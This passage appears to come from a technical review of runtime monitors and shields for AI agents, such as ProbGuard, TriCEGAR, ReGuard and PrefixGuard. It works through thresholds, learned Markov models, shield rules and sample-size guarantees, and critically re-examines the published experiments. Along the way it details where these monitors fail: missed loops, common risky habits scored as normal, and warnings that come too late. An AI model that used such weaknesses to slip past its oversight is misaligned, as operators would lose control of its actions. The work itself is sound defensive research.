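In the earlier example, where the agent is about to leave the kitchen with the stove on, the monitor adds this alert because $P_{safe}$ is 0.86, below the $\theta$ of 0.9. The agent may still ignore the alert and leave. The monitor looks up $P_{safe}$ from three stove predicates, which describe the agent's current state but not its plans, so it would add the same alert if the agent were about to turn the stove off. A language model can probably cope with an unnecessary warning, since its prompt contains both the rule and the plan. In "stop" mode, however, the monitor would end the run whether the agent was about to leave or to turn the stove off.

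Halting can also cause the accident it is supposed to prevent. If the monitor halts the household agent in the hallway, the stove stays on because the agent never returns to it. Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2026), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, give the example of an AI system that refuses to steer a fast car heading for an obstacle. In their driving simulation, a monitor that could only halt the agent had the lowest failure rate, but only because halting ended the simulation before the crash. With this monitor, the agent reached its goal no more often than without one.

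Where halting is safe, as it usually is just before a commit, a rough calculation gives a suitable threshold. Let $L$ be the cost of abandoning the task and $H$ the cost of an accident. If the monitor has only one chance to act, it should halt when $(1-P_{safe})H>L$, so

$$\theta = 1-\frac{L}{H}.$$

If an accident is ten times as bad as a lost task, the threshold is $\theta=0.9$. A lower threshold may be better if the monitor can still halt at a later step. A re-prompt does much less harm than a lost task, so it justifies a higher threshold. An operator could therefore set two thresholds and have the monitor issue an alert at the higher one and halt the agent at the lower one.

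### Shields

A shield controls which actions the agent can carry out. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) introduced shields for agents that learn by trial and error from rewards. The shield can either offer the agent only safe actions to choose from or replace an unsafe choice with a safe one.

One of their examples is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. The valve lets in up to two litres per second when open, and once opened or closed, it must stay that way for at least three seconds. The shield therefore blocks the valve from opening when the level is above 93 litres.

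Alshiekh and colleagues compute the shield from a game in which one player chooses the agent's actions and the other chooses the environment's responses. The shield permits an action if the agent can still avoid every unsafe state, whatever the environment does. They prove that the shield keeps the agent safe and blocks no more actions than necessary. The proof requires a conservative model, one that includes everything the environment can do. A model built from counts in logs does not meet this requirement, because it omits any behavior that has not yet occurred in the logs.

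On the log of 100 commits, such a shield would forbid every commit, since the build broke even after three of the 60 tested ones. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, instead permit actions whose risk is not much higher than that of the safest alternative. The risk of action $a$ in state $s$ is

$$\mathrm{val}_s(a)=\sum_{s'}P(s,a,s')\,x_{s'},$$

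where $x_{s'}$ is $P_{\min}$ of a violation from $s'$, the lowest risk that later choices can achieve. The shield permits $a$ if

$$\delta\cdot\mathrm{val}_s(a)\;\le\;\min_{a'}\mathrm{val}_s(a').$$

The parameter $\delta$ lies between 0 and 1, and a larger value makes the shield stricter. At $\delta=1$ the shield permits only the safest actions, at $\delta=0.5$ it permits actions with up to twice the lowest risk, and at $\delta=0$ it permits every action. The safest action is always permitted, so the agent always has at least one action available.

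### One decision about a commit

Suppose the coding agent proposes to commit a change without running the tests. The risk of this action, estimated from the log, is 0.75. The log contains no failed test runs, so the risk for "run the tests" in this table is an invented figure, set somewhat above the 0.05 for commits whose tests passed.

| Action | Risk | Risk × $\delta$, with $\delta=0.5$ | Lowest risk | Decision |
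|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commit at once | 0.75 | 0.375 | 0.10 | Block |
| Run the tests | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.10 | Permit |

The shield blocks the untested commit for any $\delta$ above about 0.13. Once the tests have passed, the agent is in a different state, where a commit has a risk of 0.05, and the shield applies the same rule to the risks in that state.

ProbGuard's Markov chain cannot support this decision. For "change ready" it contains only the average risk of 0.33, with no separate figures for the two actions, so it cannot determine which one to block. With $\theta=0.9$, the monitor would intervene in all 100 cases, including the 60 in which the agent was about to run the tests. Its alert is therefore advice, and the ProbGuard paper describes the intervention as advisory.

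Developers can partly get around this when they know where an action leads. Leaving the kitchen takes the household agent from "cooking" to "away", so they could assign this action the risk at "away", 0.625. Turning off the stove leads to "off", where the risk is 0. This method fails for a commit, because the developers do not know whether the build will break.

TriCEGAR's MDP has the counts needed to compute a risk for each action, but Koohestani and colleagues propose only warnings. A shield built on this MDP would also be limited because the MDP's actions are types of tool and leave out the arguments of the tool call. The shield could replace a commit with a test run, which needs few arguments, but it could not write an edit to a source file. It also could not distinguish deleting a temporary file from deleting the user's folder unless the abstract state recorded the difference.

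A shield for a language-model agent would more often have to refuse a tool call and ask for another. Alshiekh and colleagues also let the agent submit a ranked list of actions, from which the shield takes the first safe one. A language model could rank complete tool calls in the same way.

### When the agent can always do nothing

The file-reading loop that reduced $P_{\min}$ to zero also makes the $\delta$ rule too strict. When the lowest risk is zero and $\delta$ is above zero, the shield permits only actions with zero risk. It would block even a commit made after the tests had passed, which has a risk of 0.05.

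Jansen and colleagues suggest lowering $\delta$ when the agent stops making progress. That does not help here, because the shield blocks the tested commit until $\delta$ reaches zero, and at zero it permits untested commits too. A rule based on the difference between the risks would work better. A shield that permits any action with a risk up to 0.1 above the minimum lets tested commits through and blocks untested ones.

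Jansen and colleagues also consider an absolute limit $\lambda$ on each action's risk, assuming that all later decisions are the worst possible. This rule is much more cautious, but it can leave the agent with no permitted action. Even with the risks in the commit table, a limit of 0.08 would block both committing and running the tests.

### Small risks that add up

Limiting the risk of each action does not limit the risk of the whole run. If a shield permits ten tested commits, each with a 5% chance of breaking the build, the chance of at least one broken build is about 40%. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) shows that $\delta$-type shields give no guarantee about the total risk, and that any shield that enforces a limit on total risk must sometimes interfere with an agent that would have stayed within it.

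Their proof also applies to a coding agent. Suppose half its tasks are in repository A and half in repository B, and at most half of all tasks may end in a broken build. In each repository, the agent can choose a reckless action that always breaks the build or a careful one that never does. An agent that is reckless in only one repository stays within the limit. But a shield handling a task in A has no information about what the agent would do in B. If the shield permits the reckless action in both repositories, an agent that is always reckless will break every build. If it blocks the action in either one, it interferes with an agent that is reckless only there and was therefore within the limit.

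Heck and colleagues therefore propose shields that take the run's history into account. An optimistic shield adds up the risk the agent has taken beyond the minimum, and permits only the safest actions once the total exceeds the limit. A pessimistic shield assumes the worst about everything it cannot observe. In their experiments, the optimistic shield blocked only a few clearly dangerous actions, while the pessimistic one was as restrictive as a classical shield. They also build shields from logged histories and actions. These shields become more permissive as the log grows but still respect the limit. This method uses the log only to determine what the shield permits, so developers must already have an MDP that supplies the transition probabilities.

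### Shields computed from learned models

Jansen and colleagues learn part of their MDP for Pac-Man by counting how often the ghosts make each move in small mazes, given the player's relative position. They then use these frequencies in larger mazes. The maze layout and the effects of the player's moves are known. The model checker computes only ten steps ahead, partly because errors in the learned probabilities accumulate over longer periods.

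Across 300 training games on the smallest board, with one ghost, the shield raised the share of wins from 4% to 84%. On the largest board, with four ghosts, the player scored higher with the shield but won no games with or without it. Jansen and colleagues explain that ten steps are too few to avoid being surrounded.

To build a shield for an AI agent, developers would have to learn nearly the whole MDP. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses this problem for reinforcement learning. Rarely used actions are a particular danger. Suppose the coding agent has twice amended its previous commit instead of making a new one, and the build did not break either time. Plain counting gives this action a risk of zero. The shield then blocks running the tests, which has a risk of 0.10, and forces the agent to amend the commit, even though that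 action has the least evidence behind it.

Laplace smoothing with $\alpha=1$ would raise the estimate for amending to $(0+1)/(2+2)=0.25$, and running the tests would again be the safest action. Without smoothing, an action the agent has never tried in a state has no estimate. The developers must then choose between blocking it, which excludes harmless new behaviour, and permitting it without a check.

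### Guardrails that learn a fallback

Pandya and colleagues train a guardrail called ReGuard that both detects danger and supplies an alternative action. It uses a *failure margin* $\ell(s)$, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle or the money left in a budget, which is negative once the agent has failed. The value of a situation $z$ is

$$V(z)=\max_{\pi}\,\min_{t\ge0}\,\ell(s_t),$$

the smallest margin the run will reach if the best possible policy $\pi$ takes over. For each proposed action $a$, ReGuard estimates the corresponding value $Q(z,a)$, assuming that the guardrail does its best to stay safe afterwards. If $Q(z,a)$ is positive, the agent's action goes ahead. Otherwise a learned *fallback policy* chooses a different one.

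Like $P_{\min}$, this calculation assumes good decisions later on, but ReGuard has a fallback policy that can actually make them.

In one experiment, an agent had to reduce a shopping cart from $469.89 to at most $50, and could remove no more than five items before checkout. Removing any item lowers the total, so checking each step on its own would reveal no problem. But an unshielded language model used some of its removals on cheap items and finished at $118.98. ReGuard removed items that brought the total down to $40.94.

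ReGuard trains a single small language model as both the monitor and the fallback. In the driving simulation, Pandya and colleagues also combined a separately trained fallback with a monitor that predicted only whether the next action would cause a crash. This barely improved the agent's success rate, because the monitor often triggered the fallback when a crash was already unavoidable. ReGuard did better but still overestimated its ability to recover. It identified only 56% of the actions from which its fallback could not keep the car safe.

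The training also needs a simulator that shows which actions lead to failure, and the resulting guardrail works for one fixed safety rule. Developers can learn a Markov model from logs alone and query it about a new rule, as long as its abstract states distinguish the cases that matter to that rule.

### Unusual runs

TriCEGAR's other warning signal, the score for unusual runs described earlier, requires no definition of failure. To use it during a run, Koohestani and colleagues take the logarithm of the score over the first $k$ steps:

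$$\ell_k(\rho)=\sum_{i=0}^{k-1}\log P(s_i,a_i,s_{i+1}).$$

This *log-likelihood* can only stay level or fall as a run continues, since no probability exceeds 1. If every step has a probability of 0.9, it is about −1.1 after 10 steps and −5.3 after 50. A long run would therefore look unusual merely because it is long. To avoid this, the monitor compares runs at fixed checkpoints, such as 10, 20 and 30 steps. At checkpoint $k$ it takes all past runs with at least $k$ steps, cuts them to their first $k$, and computes the mean $\mu_k$ and standard deviation $\sigma_k$ of their log-likelihoods. It warns if

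$$\ell_k(\rho)<\mu_k-z\,\sigma_k.$$

With $z=1.645$, about 5% of normal runs trigger a warning at any one checkpoint if the log-likelihoods follow a normal distribution. More than 5% will trigger one at some point in the run, because each checkpoint is another chance for a false alarm.

The commit log shows that this signal does not measure danger. The table's third column gives a single commit's contribution to TriCEGAR's score, and the last column adds the logarithm of how often the agent made that choice.

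| Choice | Build | TriCEGAR's score | Score including the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests, then commit | Held | −0.05 | −0.56 |
| Tests, then commit | Broke | −3.00 | −3.51 |
| Commit at once | Held | −1.39 | −2.30 |
| Commit at once | Broke | −0.29 | −1.20 |

This kind of monitor rates an untested commit as more unusual when it succeeds than when it breaks the build. Including the agent's choices in the calculation doesn't change this order, because the agent often skips the tests. The monitor will rate any dangerous habit that is common in the log as normal.

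Unusual runs may also be harmless. TriCEGAR does not smooth its probabilities, so a transition that never occurred in the log has probability zero and makes the run's log-likelihood minus infinity. The run then triggers a warning at every later checkpoint that has past runs for comparison, even if the agent has only used a new tool to read a file. Koohestani and colleagues report many false positives in their trial with a file-handling agent.

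The runtime rule can completely miss an endless loop, one of the main failures it is meant to detect. A loop that stays in one abstract state does not lower the score, and once a run is longer than all past runs, the monitor has nothing to compare it with.

The signal may be more useful for checking the risk estimate. If a run contains transitions that are rare or absent in the log, the log provides little evidence for the monitor's prediction, so an operator has reason to distrust even a high $P_{safe}$.

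## What the experiments found

Most of the evidence on how well these monitors work comes from the ProbGuard paper, which covers simulated cars and simulated household agents. The trial of TriCEGAR was much smaller. Two studies from 2026 add evidence from logs of real language-model agents and also test whether a small set of states is a good basis for predicting failure.

### Warning times and false alarms in simulated driving

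ProbGuard learned a Markov chain from 30 traces of each of seven driving scenarios designed to produce violations. The *advance warning time*, in seconds, runs from when the predicted probability of staying safe first falls below $\theta$ to the violation. The baseline was REDriver, an earlier monitor from an overlapping team. It calculates how far the car is from breaking a rule, in raw units such as metres or kilometres per hour, and warns when this margin falls below a threshold $\sigma$. A larger threshold makes either monitor stricter.

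| Scenario and rule | ProbGuard, $\theta=0.3$ | $\theta=0.5$ | $\theta=0.7$ | REDriver, $\sigma=0.4$ | $\sigma=0.8$ | $\sigma=1.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Stop after yellow light | 15.84 | 15.84 | 15.84 | 0 | 0 | 15.84 |
| 2. Stop at red light | 13.41 | 13.41 | 13.41 | 0 | 0 | 3.30 |
| 3. No collision | 0.34 | 1.76 | 23.87 | 0.38 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| 4. Stop at red light | 0.01 | 0.01 | 15.15 | 0 | 0 | 3.53 |
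| 5. Stop at red light | 6.22 | 9.33 | 21.06 | 4.08 | 5.04 | 8.04 |
| 6. No collision | 12.57 | 23.02 | 38.66 | 0.58 | 1.18 | 1.71 |
| 7. Stop in traffic jam | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.21 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| False alarms on safe runs | 0% | 75% | 100% | not reported | not reported | not reported |

ProbGuard's longest advance warning, 38.66 seconds, comes at $\theta=0.7$, where it also raised an alarm on every safe run. A monitor that raises an alarm on every run can warn early without predicting anything, so the useful results are those at $\theta=0.3$, where the longest warning is 15.84 seconds. At that threshold, ProbGuard warns earlier than REDriver at its strictest setting in two scenarios, at the same time in two and later in three. REDriver may raise many false alarms at its strictest setting, but we can't tell which monitor is better without knowing how many.

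The false-alarm rates are hard to judge because the ProbGuard paper doesn't report how many safe traces there were, only that they cover six scenarios, including pedestrian crossings and lane changes. The 75% rate cannot be a share of the six scenarios, since that would be four and a half. If it is a share of traces, the smallest number that covers all six scenarios and allows exactly 75% is eight. With eight safe traces, a monitor with a true false-alarm rate of 31% would still raise no alarm about one time in twenty. The 0% rate at $\theta=0.3$ may therefore be weak evidence.

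The high rates at the other thresholds are less surprising. In the left turn of scenario 3, the learned probability of staying safe is only 0.53 even for a slow car with no priority vehicle ahead, so a threshold of 0.7 triggers an alarm. The paper calls such probabilities well calibrated, but it doesn't compare them with how often cars in those states crashed. Chains learned from scenarios that provoke accidents will probably overstate the risk in ordinary traffic.

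In scenarios 1, 2 and 7 the warning time is the same at all three thresholds. The paper treats this as a sign of robust prediction, but it could also happen if all 30 learning traces of a scenario ended in the violation. Plain counting would then give every state in those traces a zero probability of staying safe, and the monitor would warn at the first step whatever the car did. The yellow-light result supports this explanation. The rule gives the car ten seconds to stop, yet the warning came 15.84 seconds before the violation, more than five seconds before the ten-second limit began to run. REDriver's strictest setting gives exactly the same 15.84 seconds, as it would if both monitors raised the alarm as soon as the run began. The paper doesn't report how many learning traces ended in a violation, so this explanation is a guess.

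Some warnings come too late to be useful. In scenario 4, ProbGuard at $\theta=0.3$ warns 0.01 seconds ahead on average, but a single check takes about 0.1 seconds. Because a check takes as long as a control cycle, the developers suggest running the monitor only once every ten cycles, or every half second to a second. At one check per second, the monitor could also miss the 0.34-second warning window in scenario 3 and the 0.77-second window in scenario 7.

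### Safety and task completion in the household

The household tests use SafeAgentBench, a collection of simulated tasks with safety rules about objects and appliances. The agent runs on GPT-4o-mini, and the monitor learns from 30 traces per task. The developers tried the "stop" mode at four thresholds and the "reflect" mode (labelled "re-prompt" in the table) at one. The last two columns, calculated from the first two, compare each setting with the unmonitored agent.

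| Monitor | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks | Unsafe runs prevented | Completions lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.63% | 59.38% | – | – |
| Stop, $\theta=0.3$ | 29.17% | 48.96% | 28% | 18% |
| Stop, $\theta=0.5$ | 21.35% | 41.14% | 47% | 31% |
| Stop, $\theta=0.7$ | 5.20% | 20.31% | 87% | 66% |
| Stop, $\theta=0.9$ | 2.60% | 10.42% | 94% | 82% |
| Re-prompt, $\theta=0.9$ | 14.07% | 47.74% | 65% | 20% |

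Without a monitor, the unsafe and completion rates add up to 100%, so each run seems to count as either unsafe or completed. A monitor that halted runs at random would stop equal shares of the unsafe runs and of the runs that would have completed the task. ProbGuard's stop mode does only modestly better than that at every threshold. At $\theta=0.9$ it prevents 94% of unsafe runs, largely because it halts nearly everything, including 82% of the runs that would have completed the task.

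The *AUROC*, a common summary of such trade-offs, is the probability that a randomly chosen bad run gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen good one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. If we treat the four stop settings as points on one curve and join them with straight lines, the AUROC is about 0.63. This rough figure suggests that the predictions separate safe from unsafe runs only weakly, even with hand-written predicates and a chain learned for each task.

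Re-prompting looks much better. It loses about as many completions as stopping at $\theta=0.3$ but prevents more than twice as many unsafe runs. The monitor makes the same prediction as in stop mode at $\theta=0.9$, so the improvement comes from the agent's response to the alert. It is unclear how much the prediction contributes. In stop mode at this threshold, about 87% of runs ended neither unsafe nor completed, presumably because the monitor halted them. Those runs would have received an alert in re-prompt mode, so nearly every run received one. An agent whose prompt repeated the safety rule at every step might do as well, but the developers did not test one.

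The ProbGuard paper does not give the number of test runs either. Most of the rates would fit 192 runs, in which case 2.60% is five unsafe runs. The developers set the language model's temperature to 0, which makes it nearly always choose the most likely next word. Repeated runs of one task will then be very similar, so 30 of them provide less information than 30 independent runs. Even 30 independent runs would be far fewer than the paper's statistical guarantee requires.

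A newer agent could change the trade-off considerably, since GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024. With GPT-4o-mini, stopping at $\theta=0.5$ prevented 19 unsafe runs and 18 completions per 100 runs. If a better agent were unsafe in only 4% of runs and the monitor's detection rates stayed the same, stopping would prevent two unsafe runs and 29 completions per 100. Re-prompting might work better than stopping with a stronger model, which would probably make better use of an alert. Such a model might also follow the safety rule from the start, in which case the monitor would rarely be needed.

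### Running cost and the comparison with AgentSpec

For the household agents, looking up the risk takes 5–8 milliseconds with the smallest Markov models, 13 with 8 abstract states, 28 with 16 and less than 50 with 32. The developers describe the lookup as constant-time, although the measured time grows with the number of states. The delay hardly matters for models of this size, since a language model takes much longer to choose an action.

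The comparison with AgentSpec, the rule-based framework, is limited. ProbGuard used 12.05% fewer tokens (the pieces of text a language model reads and writes) on average, because it ends or redirects bad runs earlier. However, a monitor that halts runs early saves tokens whether or not it halts the right ones, and the paper does not state the mode or threshold behind the figure. The paper also gives no unsafe or completion rates for AgentSpec on these tasks, so it does not directly test the main argument for ProbGuard, that a learned forecast prevents accidents that step-by-step rules would miss.

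### TriCEGAR's trial on file operations

Koohestani and colleagues tested only the warning signal for unusual runs. They generated 1,000 baseline traces of random file operations, with varying lengths and shares of reads and writes. They also generated 1,000 test traces with added anomalies, such as extremely long or short runs, unbalanced reading and writing, and malformed file paths. TriCEGAR detected the anomalies in length and in the balance of reads and writes, but also raised many false alarms about the balance. The researchers report no detection or false-alarm rates, and no result for the malformed paths.

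A step counter would also find runs of extreme length, so the balance of reads and writes is the more informative test. Because TriCEGAR's score leaves out how often the agent chooses each tool, an unusual mix of reads and writes affects it only indirectly, by changing the abstract state. Koohestani and colleagues blame overly general abstract states and expect their planned refinement loop to help. The trial also didn't compare $P_{\max}$ of success or $P_{\min}$ of failure with how runs ended, so the accuracy of TriCEGAR's risk figures remains unmeasured.

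### Predicting failure from public agent logs

In *Automata from Agent Traces*, Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) learn automata from twelve public datasets of agent runs in areas such as coding, web navigation and customer service. They reduce each message in a trace to an *activity*, such as "search", "edit" or the name of a tool. They then build a prefix tree and merge all nodes that end in the same activity. The resulting automaton has one state per activity plus a start state, or 7 to 43 states depending on the dataset. Building it takes at most about a tenth of a second.

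The automaton's state is in effect the last activity, so adding transition frequencies makes it a Markov chain over activities. It describes the order of events well. On average, at least 99.7% of the activities in each held-out run followed a transition that the automaton had kept from the training runs, while at least 99.9% of shuffled runs contained at least one transition that it lacked. The Markov property holds only partly. For SWE-agent, a coding agent that works on GitHub issues, knowing the last activity reduces the uncertainty about the next one from 2.16 bits to 1.06. Knowing the last two reduces it to 0.80, and knowing a third reduces it almost no further.

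Whether a run fits the automaton predicts failure no better than chance (AUROC about 0.5). Cho and colleagues therefore record what happened in each state, including the number of visits, the length of messages and the share of errors. They add measures of how surprising the transitions were and train a classifier on all the features. On nine datasets with usable outcomes, its AUROC on held-out runs ranges from 0.70 to 0.94. It is 0.89 on ATBench, the only one of the nine labeled for safety instead of task success.

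They also re-implemented ProbGuard's method on five of the datasets. These logs have no hand-written predicates, so they used the activities as abstract states and treated the activities most associated with failure as unsafe. To favor ProbGuard, they tried 20 configurations per dataset and kept the best. The table gives the AUROC.

| Dataset | ProbGuard's method without predicates | Classifier on per-state features |
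|---|---|---|
| Customer service, telecom | 0.709 | 0.941 |
| Customer service, airline | 0.723 | 0.864 |
| Customer service, retail | 0.566 | 0.779 |
| SWE-agent (coding) | 0.683 | 0.799 |
| SWE-smith (coding) | 0.525 | 0.703 |
| Mean | 0.641 | 0.817 |

The gap more likely comes from what each method does with the states than from the number of states. ProbGuard's method reduces a run to the probability of reaching certain activities, while the classifier also uses error counts and message lengths and learns from outcomes how to weigh them. Cho and colleagues attribute the gap partly to ProbGuard having too few visits to each state when activities are used as symbolic states. That cannot be the reason, because their own automaton also has one state per activity.

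Their other baselines support this reading. One compares how well a new run fits two chains, one learned from successful runs and the other from failed runs. On SWE-agent, this gives an AUROC of only 0.626, which rises to 0.813 when information about what happened in each state is added. On SWE-smith, where the gap is negligible, the chains do as well as the richer features.

The re-implementation follows a 2025 version of ProbGuard, in which $\theta$ capped the probability of becoming unsafe, so a smaller value was stricter. Threshold settings from that version are not directly comparable with those from the ASE 2026 version.

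### From classifying finished runs to warning during them

An AUROC of 0.94 on finished runs does not show that a classifier can monitor runs in progress well. On SWE-agent, a simpler classifier gives the most weight to whether the run ended by submitting a solution, which is unknown until the end. A similar classifier reaches 0.73 using only the first half of each run, compared with 0.77 using complete runs. Even 0.73 is somewhat too high as an estimate of live performance, because nobody knows during a live run when half of it is over. Failed runs on SWE-agent are 29 steps longer on average, so the length of the first half carries information about the outcome.

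Cho and colleagues also simulated a live monitor with two rules, based on how much the agent cycles through the same states and how many different states it has visited. On SWE-agent, the monitor caught 95.5% of failing runs, on average 32% of the way through, and 85.9% of its alarms were correct. Because 84.3% of all runs failed, an alarm on every run would have been correct almost as often. These figures imply that the monitor also flagged about 84% of successful runs. A stricter rule raised no false alarms but caught only 11.3% of failures.

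On the customer-service datasets, a single automaton built from the runs of four models fits each model's runs perfectly, which is encouraging for anyone who replaces the language model inside an agent. Failure prediction carries over less well, with an average AUROC of 0.877 when training and test runs come from the same model and 0.786 when they come from different ones. The tools and instructions seem to determine which steps can follow which, while the signs of failure seem to depend more on the model.

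### States compared with models that read the whole prefix

Cho and colleagues found a small advantage for states when they trained three types of neural network on seven datasets. Features from the automaton gave better results than features of the activity sequence in 20 of 21 cases, usually by a few hundredths of AUROC. With enough training data, we would expect a neural network that reads the run so far (the *prefix*) to predict better than a Markov monitor, because it has more information. The automaton's features may have done better because they included message lengths and errors, which the sequence features lacked.

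Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *PrefixGuard*, make a cleaner comparison, since they train a neural network and an automaton on the same events. Their data come from four benchmarks and cover 17 agents and 39 language models. The method works as follows:

1. Convert each step into a record of the action, tool, arguments, result and status, then into a list of weighted word frequencies.
2. Train a small network to sort the steps into 16 or 32 types of event. Nobody defines these types in advance. The network learns whichever ones help to predict failure.
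3. Feed the events to a *recurrent network*, which updates a fixed-size memory at each step and estimates the probability that the run will fail within the next $H$ steps.
4. Build an automaton from the same events by merging points in the runs that have similar risks.

Step 4 adapts ALERGIA. It keeps the Hoeffding tolerance but compares how often runs failed soon after each point instead of which symbol came next. In the file-deletion example, this test would keep the two histories of "task finished" separate because their outcomes differ, as long as the learned events distinguish working in a copy from working in the original.

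The main measure is the area under the precision–recall curve (*AUPRC*), which is high when the monitor ranks moments shortly before a failure above other moments. A random ranking has an AUPRC equal to the share of such moments in the data. The automata have 5 to 32 states on average and retain 90.9% of the recurrent network's AUPRC. This percentage somewhat overstates how much of the network's predictive skill they retain, because a random ranking also scores above zero. For example, if a random ranking scored 0.30 and the network 0.60, an automaton with 90.9% of the network's AUPRC would score 0.545, which is 82% of the network's improvement over chance.

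Sorting steps into event types also makes predictions slightly worse. A recurrent network that received the word frequencies directly scored 0.4 to 2.4 percentage points higher than the one that received events. So in this comparison the whole-prefix models predict better than the state-based models, and each layer of abstraction lowers predictive performance a little further.

Memory of the sequence made little difference on the four benchmarks. A network without any sequential state did slightly better than the event-based recurrent network on two of them and slightly worse on the other two, with differences of at most 2.4 points. The event-based network did 12 to 22 points better than an older type of recurrent network that also processed the whole prefix but received only the tool name and status at each step. Huang and colleagues conclude that the improvement comes from training on outcomes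 with full records of each step. Both their results and Cho's suggest that richer logged variables are likely to help a Markov monitor more than a longer memory.

A model that reads everything in a prefix also needs training on outcomes. Huang and colleagues asked a large language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, to judge 200 prefixes without training it on past runs. It did no better than a simple statistical method applied to activity counts, and far worse than their trained network.

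On SWE-agent, the recurrent network is a considerably better live monitor than the rules. Huang and colleagues set its alarm threshold so that about 10% of successful runs should trigger a false alarm. At that threshold, the network caught between 56% and 93% of failing runs, depending on the benchmark. A longer horizon $H$ produced earlier warnings but sometimes caught fewer failures, because it labels moments as risky long before anything has visibly gone wrong. Huang and colleagues have not tested the network on tasks or agents absent from the training data, where it could perform much worse.

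None of these studies compares, on the same runs, a Markov chain over well-chosen safety predicates with a trained model that reads the whole run so far. ProbGuard's household tasks would allow that comparison.

### Adding written rules to a learned automaton

Hand-written knowledge can restore some of what an automaton loses. Huang and colleagues took an automaton for customer-service agents and combined it with a small monitor for the rule that an agent must read data between any two changes to it. The construction is the same as the one ProbGuard uses for deadlines. One state of the automaton had a 13.8% risk of failure within three steps. The rule split it into three:

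| Status of the rule | Visits | Risk within three steps |
|---|---|---|
| The agent may make a change | 283 | 9.8% |
| The agent must read first | 53 | 15.8% |
| The agent has broken the rule | 69 | 30.8% |

The automaton's AUPRC rose from 0.457 to 0.510. Refinement is supposed to find this kind of split, but here people supplied the predicate.

Huang and colleagues then checked 359 runs of retail agents against five rules from the shop's written policy, including the rule that an agent may cancel only pending orders. Merging can create paths in the automaton that no run took, like the spurious counterexamples in CEGAR, so they confirmed each violation in the original trace. They found violations in 19 of the 94 failed runs and in 21 of the 265 runs that the benchmark counted as successful. A monitor trained only on task outcomes would treat those 21 runs as good behaviour.

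## How many traces a statistical guarantee needs

ProbGuard's developers learned each of their Markov chains from only 30 traces, because they wanted to see whether the monitor is useful when data are scarce. The ProbGuard paper also works out how many traces a formal guarantee would require. The guarantee is of the *probably approximately correct* (PAC) kind. Let $p$ be the true probability that a run violates the safety rule, and $\hat p$ the probability computed from the learned chain. The guarantee is then

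$$\Pr\left(|\hat p-p|\le\varepsilon\right)\ge 1-\delta,$$

where the outer probability refers to the random choice of traces. With $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$, at most one log in twenty would produce a figure more than ten percentage points from the truth.

The paper takes two versions of this guarantee from earlier work on learning Markov chains. One covers a single property. The other, which needs more traces, covers every state of the chain and a family of properties at once.

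### One property, from the start of a run

If developers record $n$ independent runs and count how many end badly, the Hoeffding bound gives the number they need:

$$n\ge\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

For $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$, the formula gives 185 traces. With 30 traces and the same $\delta$, the margin is about ±0.25, so if 12 of 30 runs violated the rule, the true rate could be between 15% and 65%.

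A different calculation is more precise when no run had a violation. If the true violation rate is $u$, the chance of seeing no violation in $N$ runs is $(1-u)^N$. Setting this to 0.05 gives the highest rate still compatible with the log at 95% confidence. This limit is 9.5% for 30 runs with no violation, and the corresponding limit for 30 runs with one violation is 14.9%.

| Statement about the risk of a whole run, at 95% confidence | Traces needed |
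|---|---|
| Within ±0.25 | 30 |
| Within ±0.1 | 185 |
| Within ±0.05 | 738 |
| Within ±0.01 | 18,445 |
| Below 10% (no violations seen) | 29 |
| Below 1% (no violations seen) | 299 |
| Below 0.1% (no violations seen) | 2,995 |

A margin of ±0.1 is wide for a monitor with a strict threshold. With $\theta=0.9$, the operator accepts a risk of at most 10%. If the estimated risk is 5%, the true risk could be 15%, and the monitor would not intervene.

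### Why the cheap guarantee is cheap

As shown earlier from the balance of visit counts, a Markov chain estimated from complete runs without smoothing predicts exactly the share of bad endings in its own log. If all $N$ runs start in the same state and $N_{bad}$ of them end badly, the predicted risk from that state is $N_{bad}/N$, whether or not the Markov property holds. The chain's risk estimate for a whole run therefore needs no more traces than counting the bad endings directly, and adds no information to that count.

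Both conditions matter in practice. Smoothing adds transitions that nobody observed, which is why the predicted risk in the earlier example was 20% even though the log contained no violations. Incomplete runs can cause larger errors. If 10 of 100 runs end in a violation and the other 90 stop at a step limit, and the chain has no final state for that outcome, the predicted risk is 100%, as in the earlier merged prefix tree.

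The theorem that the ProbGuard paper cites for a guarantee from few traces has the same scope. It covers runs that start in one fixed state and end either in failure or back at the start, which for an agent means finishing the task and being reset. The paper applies the theorem to the property that ProbGuard checks at runtime, but the monitor looks up the risk at the *current* state, and the theorem covers only the risk at the start. In the file-deletion log, the chain gives the right average risk over all runs, but it gives a risk of 50% for a run that works in a copy, where the risk should be 0. More traces of the same kind would not change that figure.

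Developers could obtain a guarantee for each abstract state by taking the runs that visited it and directly counting the share that ended badly after the first visit. This does not need the Markov property either. To cover eight states at once, they would divide $\delta$ by eight, which raises the requirement from 185 to 289 runs through each state. A state that occurs in a tenth of all runs would then need about 2,900 traces.

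A Markov chain can do better than this if the Markov property holds, because it combines evidence from runs that reached the same state by different routes. However, the number of traces needed to guarantee its estimates depends on how much small errors grow.

### The conditioning number

The guarantee that needs more traces covers the risk from every state, which a runtime monitor needs. It also covers every property in CTL, a formal language for statements such as "the run eventually reaches a collision" or "the car stays in its lane until it stops". It requires every transition probability to be accurate, and some to be extremely accurate.

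Suppose a car stays in the state "driving" with probability 0.999 at each step, crashes with probability 0.0005 and arrives with probability 0.0005. Its risk of crashing is 50%. If the learned chain has 0.0006 for a crash and 0.0004 for an arrival, each figure is off by only 0.0001, but the predicted risk is 60%. The car spends 1,000 steps in this state on average, so an error of 0.0001 per step adds up to an error of 10 percentage points in the predicted risk.

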